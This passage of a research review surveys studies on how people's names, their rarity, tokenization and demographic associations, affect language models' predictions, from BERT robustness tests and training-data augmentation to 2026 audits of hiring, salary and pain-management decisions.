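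The number of tokens in a name made no significant difference to grammar correction either, although particular tokens sometimes did. BERT's tokenizer splits "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and the model deleted "Injuin" from "Injuin Joe", perhaps because it processed "In" as a preposition. An average over all split names would hide such errors, which depend on the specific pieces.

The researchers then searched about 5,000 first names for any that would harm grammar correction in most sentences. The ten worst candidates lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points on the data used for the search and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on new data. A name that caused an error in one sentence was therefore usually harmless in others. If the same is true of Social IQa, a few peculiar names probably don't explain the whole agreement gap, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

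### Averaging over names

The remedy that Balasubramanian and colleagues propose leaves the model unchanged. A program finds the name in a text, makes M copies with standard names such as John, and combines the model's predictions for all the versions:

P_R(y | x) ∝ (1 − q) P(y | x) + q [ P(y | x) · P(y | x₁) · … · P(y | x_M) ]^(1/(M+1))

Here x is the original text, x₁ to x_M are the copies, y is a possible answer and q is the probability that the program identified the name correctly. The part in square brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean, so an answer scores well only if it is fairly probable under every name. When q is low, the formula relies more on the original text. The method also makes the model's prediction for the original text less confident before combining it with the others.

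With a single copy, the score for the worst names rose from 36.5 to 47.1 in grammar correction and from 60.9 to 68.3 in finding mentions. Scores on the original texts rose by less than a point, while scores for the best names fell. Three copies worked about as well as one, so one is enough, and using it roughly doubles the computation needed to run the model.

This makes predictions more consistent by treating a sentence about Bujalski partly as a sentence about John. That is reasonable when a name only distinguishes people, but it would be harmful if the answer depended on who the person was. The choice of standard name could also matter. For the task of finding mentions, the researchers used George Bush, the most frequent name in the training data, which a model may associate with one particular person.

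### Renaming the answer in reading comprehension

When Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced people's names in SQuAD's own questions and passages, with up to ten replacements each, BERT's F-score fell only from 82.0 to 81.9. The much higher flip rates that Shwartz and colleagues found are probably due to their templates, which always offer two people with interchangeable names. An ordinary SQuAD passage often has only one plausible answer.

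Other question datasets give very different results. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the name that answered the question with a new one throughout the passage, so the new name became the correct answer. The table shows how often BERT's answer exactly matched the correct one when that answer was a person.

| Questions | Original names | New American names | Difference |
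|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8% | 81.7% | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 69.3% | 68.0% | 1.3 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 60.8% | 2.3 |
| SearchQA | 69.7% | 54.6% | 15.1 |
| TriviaQA | 73.6% | 54.6% | 19.0 |

These differences are comparable because every row uses the same model, kind of replacement and measure. People marked the answers in the first three collections. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, the developers automatically paired each question with texts that contained the answer, whether or not the text explained it. Yan and colleagues suggest that models trained on such texts learn to rely on background knowledge, for example that Jack Higgins is a British author. That knowledge doesn't help when the name Jack Higgins is replaced. Some of the drop may also come from faulty replacements, since only 86.7 percent were correct in a manual check of 30 TriviaQA questions about people.

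The researchers replaced the names of people, organisations and places together in three ways, to separate the effect of lost knowledge from that of unfamiliar names. BERT's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.4 percent to 59.0 percent with names taken from other answers in the same test, to 50.4 percent with names from databases and to 25.4 percent with random strings. The drop with names from the same test, which were as familiar as the originals, was more than 60 percent of the drop with database names.

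### Popularity, origin and masking

Yan and colleagues also tested popularity in birth records directly, using 1,500 American first names. SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to predict hidden spans of several tokens, answered 73.0 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly with the most popular fifth of names and 72.7 percent with the least popular tenth. Accuracy was no higher with names that belonged almost entirely to one gender than with ambiguous ones. The popularity test is the closest parallel to the Social IQa comparison, and its result agrees with the finding that accuracy hardly depends on a name's popularity. The researchers did not measure agreement, so it is unknown whether answers were less consistent across the rarer names.

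The names' origin affected accuracy more than their popularity did. BERT correctly answered 44.8 percent of the TriviaQA questions about people when the names were from China (written in the Latin alphabet), compared with 54.6 percent when they were American. SpanBERT's gap was smaller (65.2 against 69.1 percent).

Because SpanBERT handled new names better, the researchers pretrained it for 8,000 more steps on predicting whole hidden names. Its accuracy on TriviaQA with random strings as names rose from 51.9 to 55.5 percent. On SearchQA with database names, it rose from 57.9 to 59.3 percent, but on SQuAD it fell from 84.9 to 84.3 percent. Some of the improvements were not statistically significant. Balasubramanian and colleagues had found SpanBERT no more stable than BERT on their tasks, so its advantage may be limited to finding answers in a passage.

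A small change in the total score can also hide larger changes that cancel out. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names of people, places and organisations into SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the test questions have no answer in the passage. The larger BERT model's overall score fell by only 1.5 percentage points, from 80.8 to 79.3 percent. But its score fell by 7.9 points on questions with an answer and rose by 4.8 on those without one, because it more often predicted that there was no answer. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are more accurate, lost 3.5 and 3.9 points overall.

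### Names and numbers in arithmetic

Newer models are much better at solving word problems, so names can be tested on school arithmetic. In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 such problems into templates and made 50 versions of each (*GSM-Symbolic*). Accuracy varied between versions when they changed only the names, but it varied more when they changed the numbers. Average accuracy with new names stayed close to accuracy on the original problems. Their "names" included places, foods and currencies, so the variation is not purely an effect of people's names.

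*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to nine languages and to models released in 2025. It used 248 problems with five new versions each. The table gives average accuracy across the languages.

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 65.9% |
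| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1% | 78.9% | 74.2% |

Changing the names lowered these models' accuracy by about one percentage point or less, while changing the numbers lowered it by 4 to 14 points. In English alone, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 94.7 percent with new names, a difference of about four of the 248 problems.

Changing the numbers in a problem is more demanding than changing the names, because it requires a new calculation and usually a new answer. Replacing Carla with Zainabu leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that had memorised the answer to a published problem could still give it. Part of the model's apparent robustness to name changes might therefore be memory. The new names were also not especially rare, because native speakers chose ones that suited each language, such as Zainabu for Swahili. These names might even make a problem read more naturally.

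Xu and colleagues' results are good evidence that names have little effect on overall arithmetic performance, but average accuracy does not rule out instability on individual problems, of the kind found in BERT's grammar corrections.

### Rare words and what a task requires

Research on ordinary words suggests when rarity is likely to matter. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase tested whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one paired with it. They then repeated the test with rarer nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the rarest set, each of these words occurs less than about once in six million words of ordinary text.

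The models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the set with the most common words to the set with the rarest, although rare words made sentences much less probable. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so the grammatical one usually remains more probable.

Accuracy fell more when a model had to know something about the particular word. One test requires the model to match "himself" or "herself" to the gender of a noun, which is harder with "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) than with "daughter". Accuracy on this test fell by an average of 7.5 points, from 97.4 percent. Accuracy fell little or even rose on tests of whether nouns and verbs agree in number, where the word endings provide the answer.

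Three native speakers also did worse with rare words on a set of tests chosen mainly because rare words had lowered the models' performance. Excluding cases where they could not decide, the speakers picked the grammatical sentence 97.7 percent of the time with common words and 87.7 percent with the rarest. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from sentences that are unclear to anyone who does not know the words.

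White and Arase left personal names unchanged, so the comparison with names is only an analogy. The analogy suggests that a rare name should be hardest for a model to handle when the task depends on knowing something about the name, such as choosing "he" or "she" for Windfield. The checkup question doesn't require that choice because its text already supplies the pronoun.

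## Changing the names in the training data

If a model answers less consistently about people with rare names because those names appeared too few times in its training data, then training it on more examples of them should narrow the gap. Changing the training data tests this more directly than comparing names in a finished model, where rare names also differ from common ones in other ways. Researchers can change the names in pretraining, fine-tuning or both, which can also show when the differences arise.

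### Names in the Social IQa training set

Jeoung and colleagues used American birth records to measure how common the first names in the Social IQa training set are. The most common tenth of names in the records made up about 66 percent of the different first names in the training set and 97 percent of all first-name occurrences. They call both figures shares of first-name "instances" in their text, but the caption of their graph shows that the 66 percent counts each name only once. On average, a name from the top tenth therefore occurs about 17 times as often in the training set as a name from outside it.

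This skew may be no greater than in the population. The thousand most popular names cover nearly three-quarters of recent births. The top tenth of names in the records, roughly ten thousand, must cover considerably more, so 97 percent could be close to their share of actual people. But even a training set that represents people accurately contains very few examples of any particular rare name.

Jeoung and colleagues conclude that it is "essential" to add more diverse first names to training data, but they did not test this by training a model on such data. Their other results are ambiguous. The agreement gap in GPT-2 appeared only during fine-tuning on the skewed dataset, which is consistent with the skew contributing to it, but the gaps in BERT and RoBERTa narrowed on the same data.

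### Balancing the names in fine-tuning

An and Rudinger tested a more balanced training set, using counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training examples with the names replaced. They used a name-recognition program to find the names in each Social IQa question; more than 99 percent of the questions contained one or two. They made copies with random names from their groups, so that names of each race, gender and number of tokens appeared equally often. This made the training set 16 times larger, with about 535,000 questions.

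An and Rudinger fine-tuned BERT on the augmented set for one epoch. It answered about 60 percent of the development questions correctly, about the same as the BERT they had fine-tuned on the original questions. They repeated their test of whether a name's group can be identified from the wrong answers BERT chooses, and could still tell the groups apart. They call the augmentation "rather ineffective" and infer that the differences come mainly from pretraining.

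This inference is partly sound, because the groups can be separable even without uneven names in fine-tuning. In the balanced set, every group of names appeared equally often in the same kinds of question, so nothing in the training examples would have taught BERT to treat the groups differently. The names in the test also appeared often in fine-tuning. If the copies drew on all 686, each name appeared in roughly 800 to 1,600 questions.

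Separability is a poor measure of how much the differences shrank, which makes it harder to conclude that pretraining is the main source. The test combines hundreds of small differences, so its accuracy can stay almost perfect while they shrink. If the words varied independently and the augmentation halved differences of a full standard deviation per word, the test would still sort practically every name correctly. A second halving would lower its accuracy to just over 80 percent. BERT's groups were almost perfectly separable before the augmentation, so the test could have missed a large improvement.

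An and Rudinger did not measure agreement, and they report accuracy only for the original development questions, not for each group of names. The augmentation could have closed the agreement gap between common and rare names without changing their result. Each of their names had at least 200 bearers, so all were far more common than Andrine or Windfield.

Some of the remaining differences may not come from pretraining text. A name split into several tokens takes up more positions in a sentence than a single-token name, even in an untrained model. An and Rudinger leave open whether augmenting the pretraining data would work better.

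### Swapping men's and women's names

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports the earliest of these experiments to treat names systematically. It changed the text used to train word embeddings, starting from a method that copies the whole text and swaps gendered words such as "man" and "woman" in the copy. An existing version of this method did not swap words that referred to a named person, to avoid sentences in which Elizabeth becomes a king. "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" therefore appeared twice unchanged, which strengthened the link between "he" and "executive".

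They also swapped the names. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in American birth records and paired each man's name with a woman's name of similar frequency and similarly strong gender association. Pairing John with Taylor would often leave the gender unchanged, since many Taylors are men. If a common name like James were paired with a rare one like Sybil, Sybil would appear so often in contexts typical of men that it might become another masculine word.

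They also swapped names and gendered words in the original documents instead of adding altered copies, so the amount of text stayed the same. Each document had a 50 percent chance of being changed. They trained word2vec embeddings on the result, using news text in one experiment and Wikipedia in another.

To measure the effect, they took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with a gender in the original embeddings and checked whether these still formed a masculine and a feminine cluster. A score of 1 means that the clusters match the genders perfectly. The score fell from almost 1 to 0.42 for news text and 0.61 for Wikipedia. Methods that did not swap names lowered the score much less. Even after the names were swapped, a classifier trained on some of the words could identify the original gender association of others 88.9 percent of the time on Wikipedia.

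The associations of the names changed less. In the original news embeddings, men's names such as John were closer to career words and women's names such as Amy were closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.74 out of a maximum of 2. The swaps reduced it to 1.45. In the Wikipedia embeddings, swapping names made no detectable difference to this test.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues deliberately kept the overall distribution of name counts about the same by pairing names of similar frequency. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the gendered contexts in which names appear, but provides no evidence about the effect of rarity.

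### Altering both stages of training

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, changed the text in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in both, so theirs is the most useful comparison of the two stages. They paid online workers to change a person's gender, race or age in passages of text, and collected 98,583 rewritten examples. They then trained a model on these examples to make such changes automatically. In one passage, it turned Queen Victoria into King Victor and changed "her mother" to "his mother" throughout.

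They ran RoBERTa's pretraining text through this rewriting model and used the result to train a new model, FairBERTa, with the same design as the smaller RoBERTa. They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary and rewritten versions of several standard language tasks. The table shows how often a model's prediction changed when they rewrote a test example, averaged over five tasks, so lower numbers are better.

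| Pretraining text | Nothing rewritten | Only fine-tuning | Only pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes | 4.75% | 4.08% | 4.25% | 3.39% |
| 160 gigabytes | 4.66% | 3.23% | 3.57% | 3.19% |

Rewriting either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning examples made predictions more stable. Rewriting the fine-tuning examples helped slightly more and meant changing far less text. Average performance on the tasks hardly changed. With ordinary fine-tuning, FairBERTa scored 84.65 and RoBERTa scored 84.29, both after pretraining on 160 gigabytes of text.

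Qian and colleagues describe the benefits of the two stages as additive. With 16 gigabytes, changing both helped more than changing either one. With 160 gigabytes, rewriting the pretraining text added only 0.04 points to the benefit of rewriting the fine-tuning data. Two of the five tasks had so few test examples (the published percentages fit totals of 196 and 248) that one changed prediction in either moves the average by more than that, 0.08 to 0.10 points.

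The results were more consistent on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For the models trained on 160 gigabytes of text, rewriting the pretraining text lowered the share of changed predictions from 7.60 percent to 5.56 percent, and rewriting the fine-tuning examples lowered it to 3.22 percent. The models trained on 16 gigabytes gave similar results (6.89, 5.61 and 3.43 percent). On this task, rewriting the fine-tuning examples had a larger effect than rewriting the pretraining text, whereas An and Rudinger inferred the opposite for Social IQa.

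The measure resembles agreement, since it records whether an answer changes when the person described changes. But the rewriting model changed pronouns, nouns and descriptions as well as names, and Qian and colleagues left a separate test of names to later work. The same rewriting model produced the altered training text and the altered test examples, so some of the improvement could come from training on text in the same style as the test examples.

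### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on balanced data can fail to remove a bias, even one that fine-tuning alone could have created. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he" as when it had used "she".

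Across the 28 occupations, such gaps were nearly the same in a model without pretraining as in the pretrained one (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies used for fine-tuning were enough to produce the pattern. Yet when Steed and colleagues balanced those biographies by pronoun, the gaps in the pretrained model hardly changed. They point out that this balancing changes how often words occur together but not the sentences they appear in.

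Steed and colleagues also found that the model's biases before and after fine-tuning were correlated, which they attribute largely to cultural associations in both the pretraining text and the biographies. Something similar may be true of names, since common names dominate both ordinary text and Social IQa, and balancing the names in one would leave the other unbalanced. If so, the failure of An and Rudinger's augmentation would show that pretraining is enough to make names separable, but not that fine-tuning contributes little.

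Experiments on image models also have mixed results. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pretraining can persist even when the fine-tuning data does not contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that models inherit such biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them. How far fine-tuning can override pretraining seems to depend on the task and on the kind of change.

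Pretraining probably matters more for newer language models, which people often use without fine-tuning them for a particular task. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports that gender bias from pretraining carried over when models such as Mistral were prompted, whereas earlier studies of fine-tuned models had found that pretraining bias had limited influence.

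### Changing how often a name appears

Two experiments from 2026 changed how often particular people, or facts about them, appeared in models' training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the researchers trained models from scratch, three for each mixture of text, all about the size of the smallest GPT-2. In some mixtures, a few countries or people received most of the mentions, and in others mentions were spread about evenly. The models learned to answer questions such as which of two people was born more recently.

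Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever name they had seen more often. When the added practice sentences mentioned some people much more than others, this tendency was strong for people's names for about the first 1,000 of 7,560 training steps. It was weaker when the sentences mentioned everyone about equally. For countries, the tendency never disappeared completely. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct country was the one mentioned more often.

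These results show that name counts can affect a model's answers, at least when it has to choose between two names. The options in the checkup question are actions, so a preference for familiar names would not favour any of them. The researchers also had to select different passages to even out the counts, which changed the topics of the text. They acknowledge that this could account for some of the effect.

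*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used newer models, including versions of Llama and Ministral, and continued their training on 4,000 sentences. The researchers varied how often an institution appeared with each of two people. They then gave the models biographies that linked both people to the institution, so mentioning it in a question did not distinguish them. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the models still shifted toward the person they had seen with the institution more often. The effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama (average slopes of 0.531 and 0.054). This experiment varied how often a name occurred with a particular word, which is different from how often the name occurred overall.

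### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would change how often a model sees a name in pretraining and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a suitable procedure in *Rewriting History*. They return to a saved copy of a partly trained model, edit selected documents in the next portion of its training text, and repeat that portion of the training. Comparing the new model with the original shows the effect of the edits. In one study, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions.

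Researchers could replace James with Andrine in some ordinary passages, which would raise Andrine's count without changing the topics. They would have to avoid passages about King James or other famous people named James. *LMEnt* (2025), a collection of pretraining text with labels showing which person or thing each mention refers to, could make this easier.

The researchers would start with several hundred rare names and randomly assign each to be added to the training data 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times. Random assignment would make the groups of names similar on average in length, origin and gender association. It would also let the researchers compare all the levels in a single pretraining run, although several runs would show how much the results vary by chance. Every name would need its own token from the start, to rule out effects of tokenization.

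The researchers could separate the effects of the two stages by fine-tuning one copy of each model on the original Social IQa questions and another on a version with balanced names, then measuring agreement, accuracy and separability for the same names. If agreement rose steadily with the number of mentions, low exposure in pretraining would be a cause of the gap. If balanced fine-tuning removed that trend, the advice of Jeoung and colleagues would work without changing pretraining. If agreement did not change with the number of mentions, something other than exposure would have to explain the gap, such as the way tokenizers split rare names.

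## Name audits of current language models

In recent name-substitution studies, researchers ask language models to make decisions about people, such as whether to interview an applicant or how to treat a patient's pain. They use chat models as released, whereas Jeoung and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on Social IQa. The decisions also resemble real ones, such as screening job applicants. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers.

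Average differences between groups in these audits are mostly small, and their direction varies between models and tasks. The audits provide little evidence about rare names because nearly all of them used names selected to signal race and gender.

### Hiring decisions from 2023 to 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively White in one and distinctively Black in the other. The model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. To study gender, the researchers compared men's and women's names of the same race in 48,048 pairs for each of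 13 models.

The table gives the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means more interviews for White names or for men's names.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps are not significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender comparison favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

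Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations. They suggest that it comes from changes in alignment training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They did not test this explanation, and GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the older generation, so the pro-White and pro-male gaps could be peculiar to it.

The researchers do not describe matching names by frequency or number of tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei found that current tokenizers keep far more White men's names whole than Black women's names, so the race comparison probably also reflects differences in tokenization. But the newer models accepted Black names at least as often as White ones, contrary to what one would expect if rare or split names generally got worse decisions.

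Most of the changed answers cancel out in the average gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. It accepted only the White name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2 percent, and it accepted only the White name in roughly 1,460 of those.

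### Testing whether a null result means anything

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of a question changes which group a model favours. Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models gave Black claimants slightly higher ratings when judging one request at a time, but ranked some minority claimants lower when comparing requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

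The study combined 12 applications from each domain with 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time. This took 40,726 requests.

Rankings of identical applications were useless because the models could give equal ranks and always did. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also used sets of four applications of different quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. The models described only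 2 percent of these as fairness tests.

The main analysis had 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None of the differences was significant after correction. Names may have made little difference, or the study may have been too small to detect their effect.

To test their usual analysis, the researchers added a disadvantage of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether the analysis recovered that size.

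| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities, but the intervals for the two smaller ones include zero. This check shows that the analysis works, but not that it could detect an effect of 0.067 positions, the largest ranking effect in the aid study.

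An equivalence test addresses the size of the effect directly. For the comparison of Black and White names in the hiring rankings, it works as follows:

1. Choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The researchers used the effect from the aid study, 0.067 positions.
2. Estimate the difference and its standard error. These were 0.008 and 0.027 positions.
3. Calculate the 90 percent confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. This gives −0.036 to 0.052.
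4. Check whether the whole interval lies between −0.067 and 0.067. It does, so the data are hard to reconcile with a difference as large as the published one.

The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate. One tests whether the difference is above −0.067 and the other whether it is below 0.067. The equivalence bound is the end of the interval farther from zero, here 0.052.

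The first sample of rankings gave a bound of 0.174, far outside the margin, so the researchers collected 3,000 more rankings. Adding data after seeing a result can bias a test, but the new rankings alone gave an estimate of 0.005 (95 percent interval −0.054 to 0.064). Their 90 percent interval, about −0.045 to 0.055, also fits within the margin.

Ratings can differ slightly and still count as equivalent. Black names received hiring ratings 0.047 points higher than White names (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.092). This interval barely excludes zero before correction, but the equivalence bound of 0.084 is within the 0.090 margin taken from the aid study. The advantage may be real but is probably smaller than the published one. The lending and triage rankings could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they do not rule out an effect of 0.067.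 The accuracy results of Jeoung and colleagues are similarly inconclusive.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference was not statistically significant.

Each name has to appear with the same applications, as an error in a side experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran shows. They tested a new wording of the rating instructions, but had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. This made Black names appear to lose 0.32 points. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

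The 40 names were not matched on frequency or token count. In a check for unusual names, leaving out each one in turn changed no main estimate by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

### Familiarity, status and ease of pronunciation

The applications came from the benchmark described in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). Its 30 full names, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, are meant to signal race and gender. To find out what else the names signal, the researchers showed them without profiles to ten volunteers and four language models.

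The volunteers recognised the intended race every time and the intended gender 97.3 percent of the time. They also read Black names as lower in social status in 56 percent of ratings, which never happened with White names. The names differed in other ways too:

| Volunteers' ratings | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from 1 (rare) to 5 (common) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |
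| Ease of pronunciation (higher is easier) | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.74 |
| Read as foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The models also recognised race every time, but their ratings of status and familiarity differed. One model classified 93 percent of the Black names as lower in status, while another classified none of them that way. Two commercial models rated the Black names as the least familiar, at 2.37 and 2.87, while two open models rated every group near the middle of the scale.

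Replacing Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington therefore changes perceived status and familiarity as well as race. The least familiar names were the easiest to pronounce, so familiarity is not the same as ease of reading. Neither rating measures how often a name occurs in training text. Morla and colleagues measured familiarity but did not hold it constant or match the names on tokens.

An audit of 7,909 decisions by four models provides some evidence against a simple penalty for unfamiliar names. The six groups of names differed significantly in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. Difficulty of pronunciation is a possible explanation, because White men's names were the second hardest group to pronounce. But when the researchers removed names with the surname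 Schroeder, which included the hardest one, White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four cases.

An earlier draft of the study contained a statistical mistake that is easy to make with long lists of names. The researchers had compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of bias. But a range usually grows with the number of scores, even if they are all random draws from the same distribution. If Rₖ is the range of k scores, the inflation is

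E[Rₖ] / E[R₂]

For six normally distributed scores, this is 2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent bias was an artefact of list length. The same problem affects any comparison of score ranges between lists of different lengths.

### Salaries and the words around a name

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, published in November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version twice, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men's versions than for women's in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

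The male and female versions of a résumé differed in name, title ("Mr." or "Mrs."/"Ms."), pronouns, and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of the descriptions from the rest, the researchers combined each kind of name line with each kind of description in 300 of the résumés. The table shows the percentage by which the male version of each part raised the regular recruiter's estimate.

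| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

For the senior expert role, the name line had a significant effect only in Llama (1.99 percent), whereas the descriptions mattered in all four models. Much of the apparent effect of gendered names in the main experiment therefore came from the words describing the person.

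The two parts add up exactly to the combined effect because each is an average over both versions of the other part. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects generally do not add up this way. In the invented example with James and Alice, changing the name adds 0.10 with "he" and 0.20 with "she", an average of 0.15. Changing the pronoun adds 0.05 for James and 0.15 for Alice, an average of 0.10. Each average includes half of the interaction, so they sum to the total effect of 0.25. The name line in the résumé experiment also contains a title and pronouns, so its effect is not a direct effect of the name.

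The instructions changed the size of the gap even when the résumé stayed the same. Mistral, acting as a regular recruiter, gave men's versions salaries 4.3 percent higher when told to base the salary on the name only, and 2.1 percent higher when told to use the entire profile. The name-only instruction widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations.

Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names in each group and put no name on more than 12 résumés, which makes it unlikely that a few odd names caused the result. They do not report matching the names on frequency or number of tokens.

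### Pain ratings and one unusual name

A single name nearly produced a false finding in another November 2026 audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). Young and Matthews gave models descriptions of patients in pain and varied only the patient's identity, by either stating race and sex or using a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment.

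In the first part of the study, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. The researchers used two names for White men, and the size of the gap depended on the name. The other groups averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the model would have appeared to treat White men differently from everyone else. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they treat this as a warning about the method. The list of rare names in the Social IQa experiment raises the same concern.

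The second part tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. None of its 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise, but 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within ten percentage points. Pain ratings for women and men did not differ in a consistent direction.

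The choice of model mattered far more. For the reference patient, whose race and sex were stated as White and male, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across configurations.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, which they call the noise floor. With patients' names in the prompts, Ministral-3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0 percent of pairs when the prompts were identical and in 18.9 percent when the patient's identity changed. Most of the disagreement between patients would therefore have occurred without any change of name. The researchers did not match names on frequency or tokens, and they note that names also suggest age, class and region.

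### A control for rare names

Only one of these audits included a control group of rare names, and it studied social status in Chile instead of gender. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared ten surnames associated with the Chilean elite, ten common surnames and ten rare surnames without a status label. Elite surnames are often uncommon, so comparing them only with common surnames could make an effect of rarity look like an effect of status.

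Eight models divided 100 probability points among possible universities or types of school for a person with each surname. All eight gave more points to high-status options for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity cannot explain the association between elite surnames and status.

The models then scored applicants with identical records for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the scores for elite and common surnames were equivalent within a tenth of a standard deviation. How strongly a model associated surnames with status did not reliably predict how much the surname affected its decisions (correlation 0.20 across the eight models). Eight models are too few to measure that correlation precisely, but the result resembles Nayeem and Rafiei's finding that differences inside a model often do not appear in its output.

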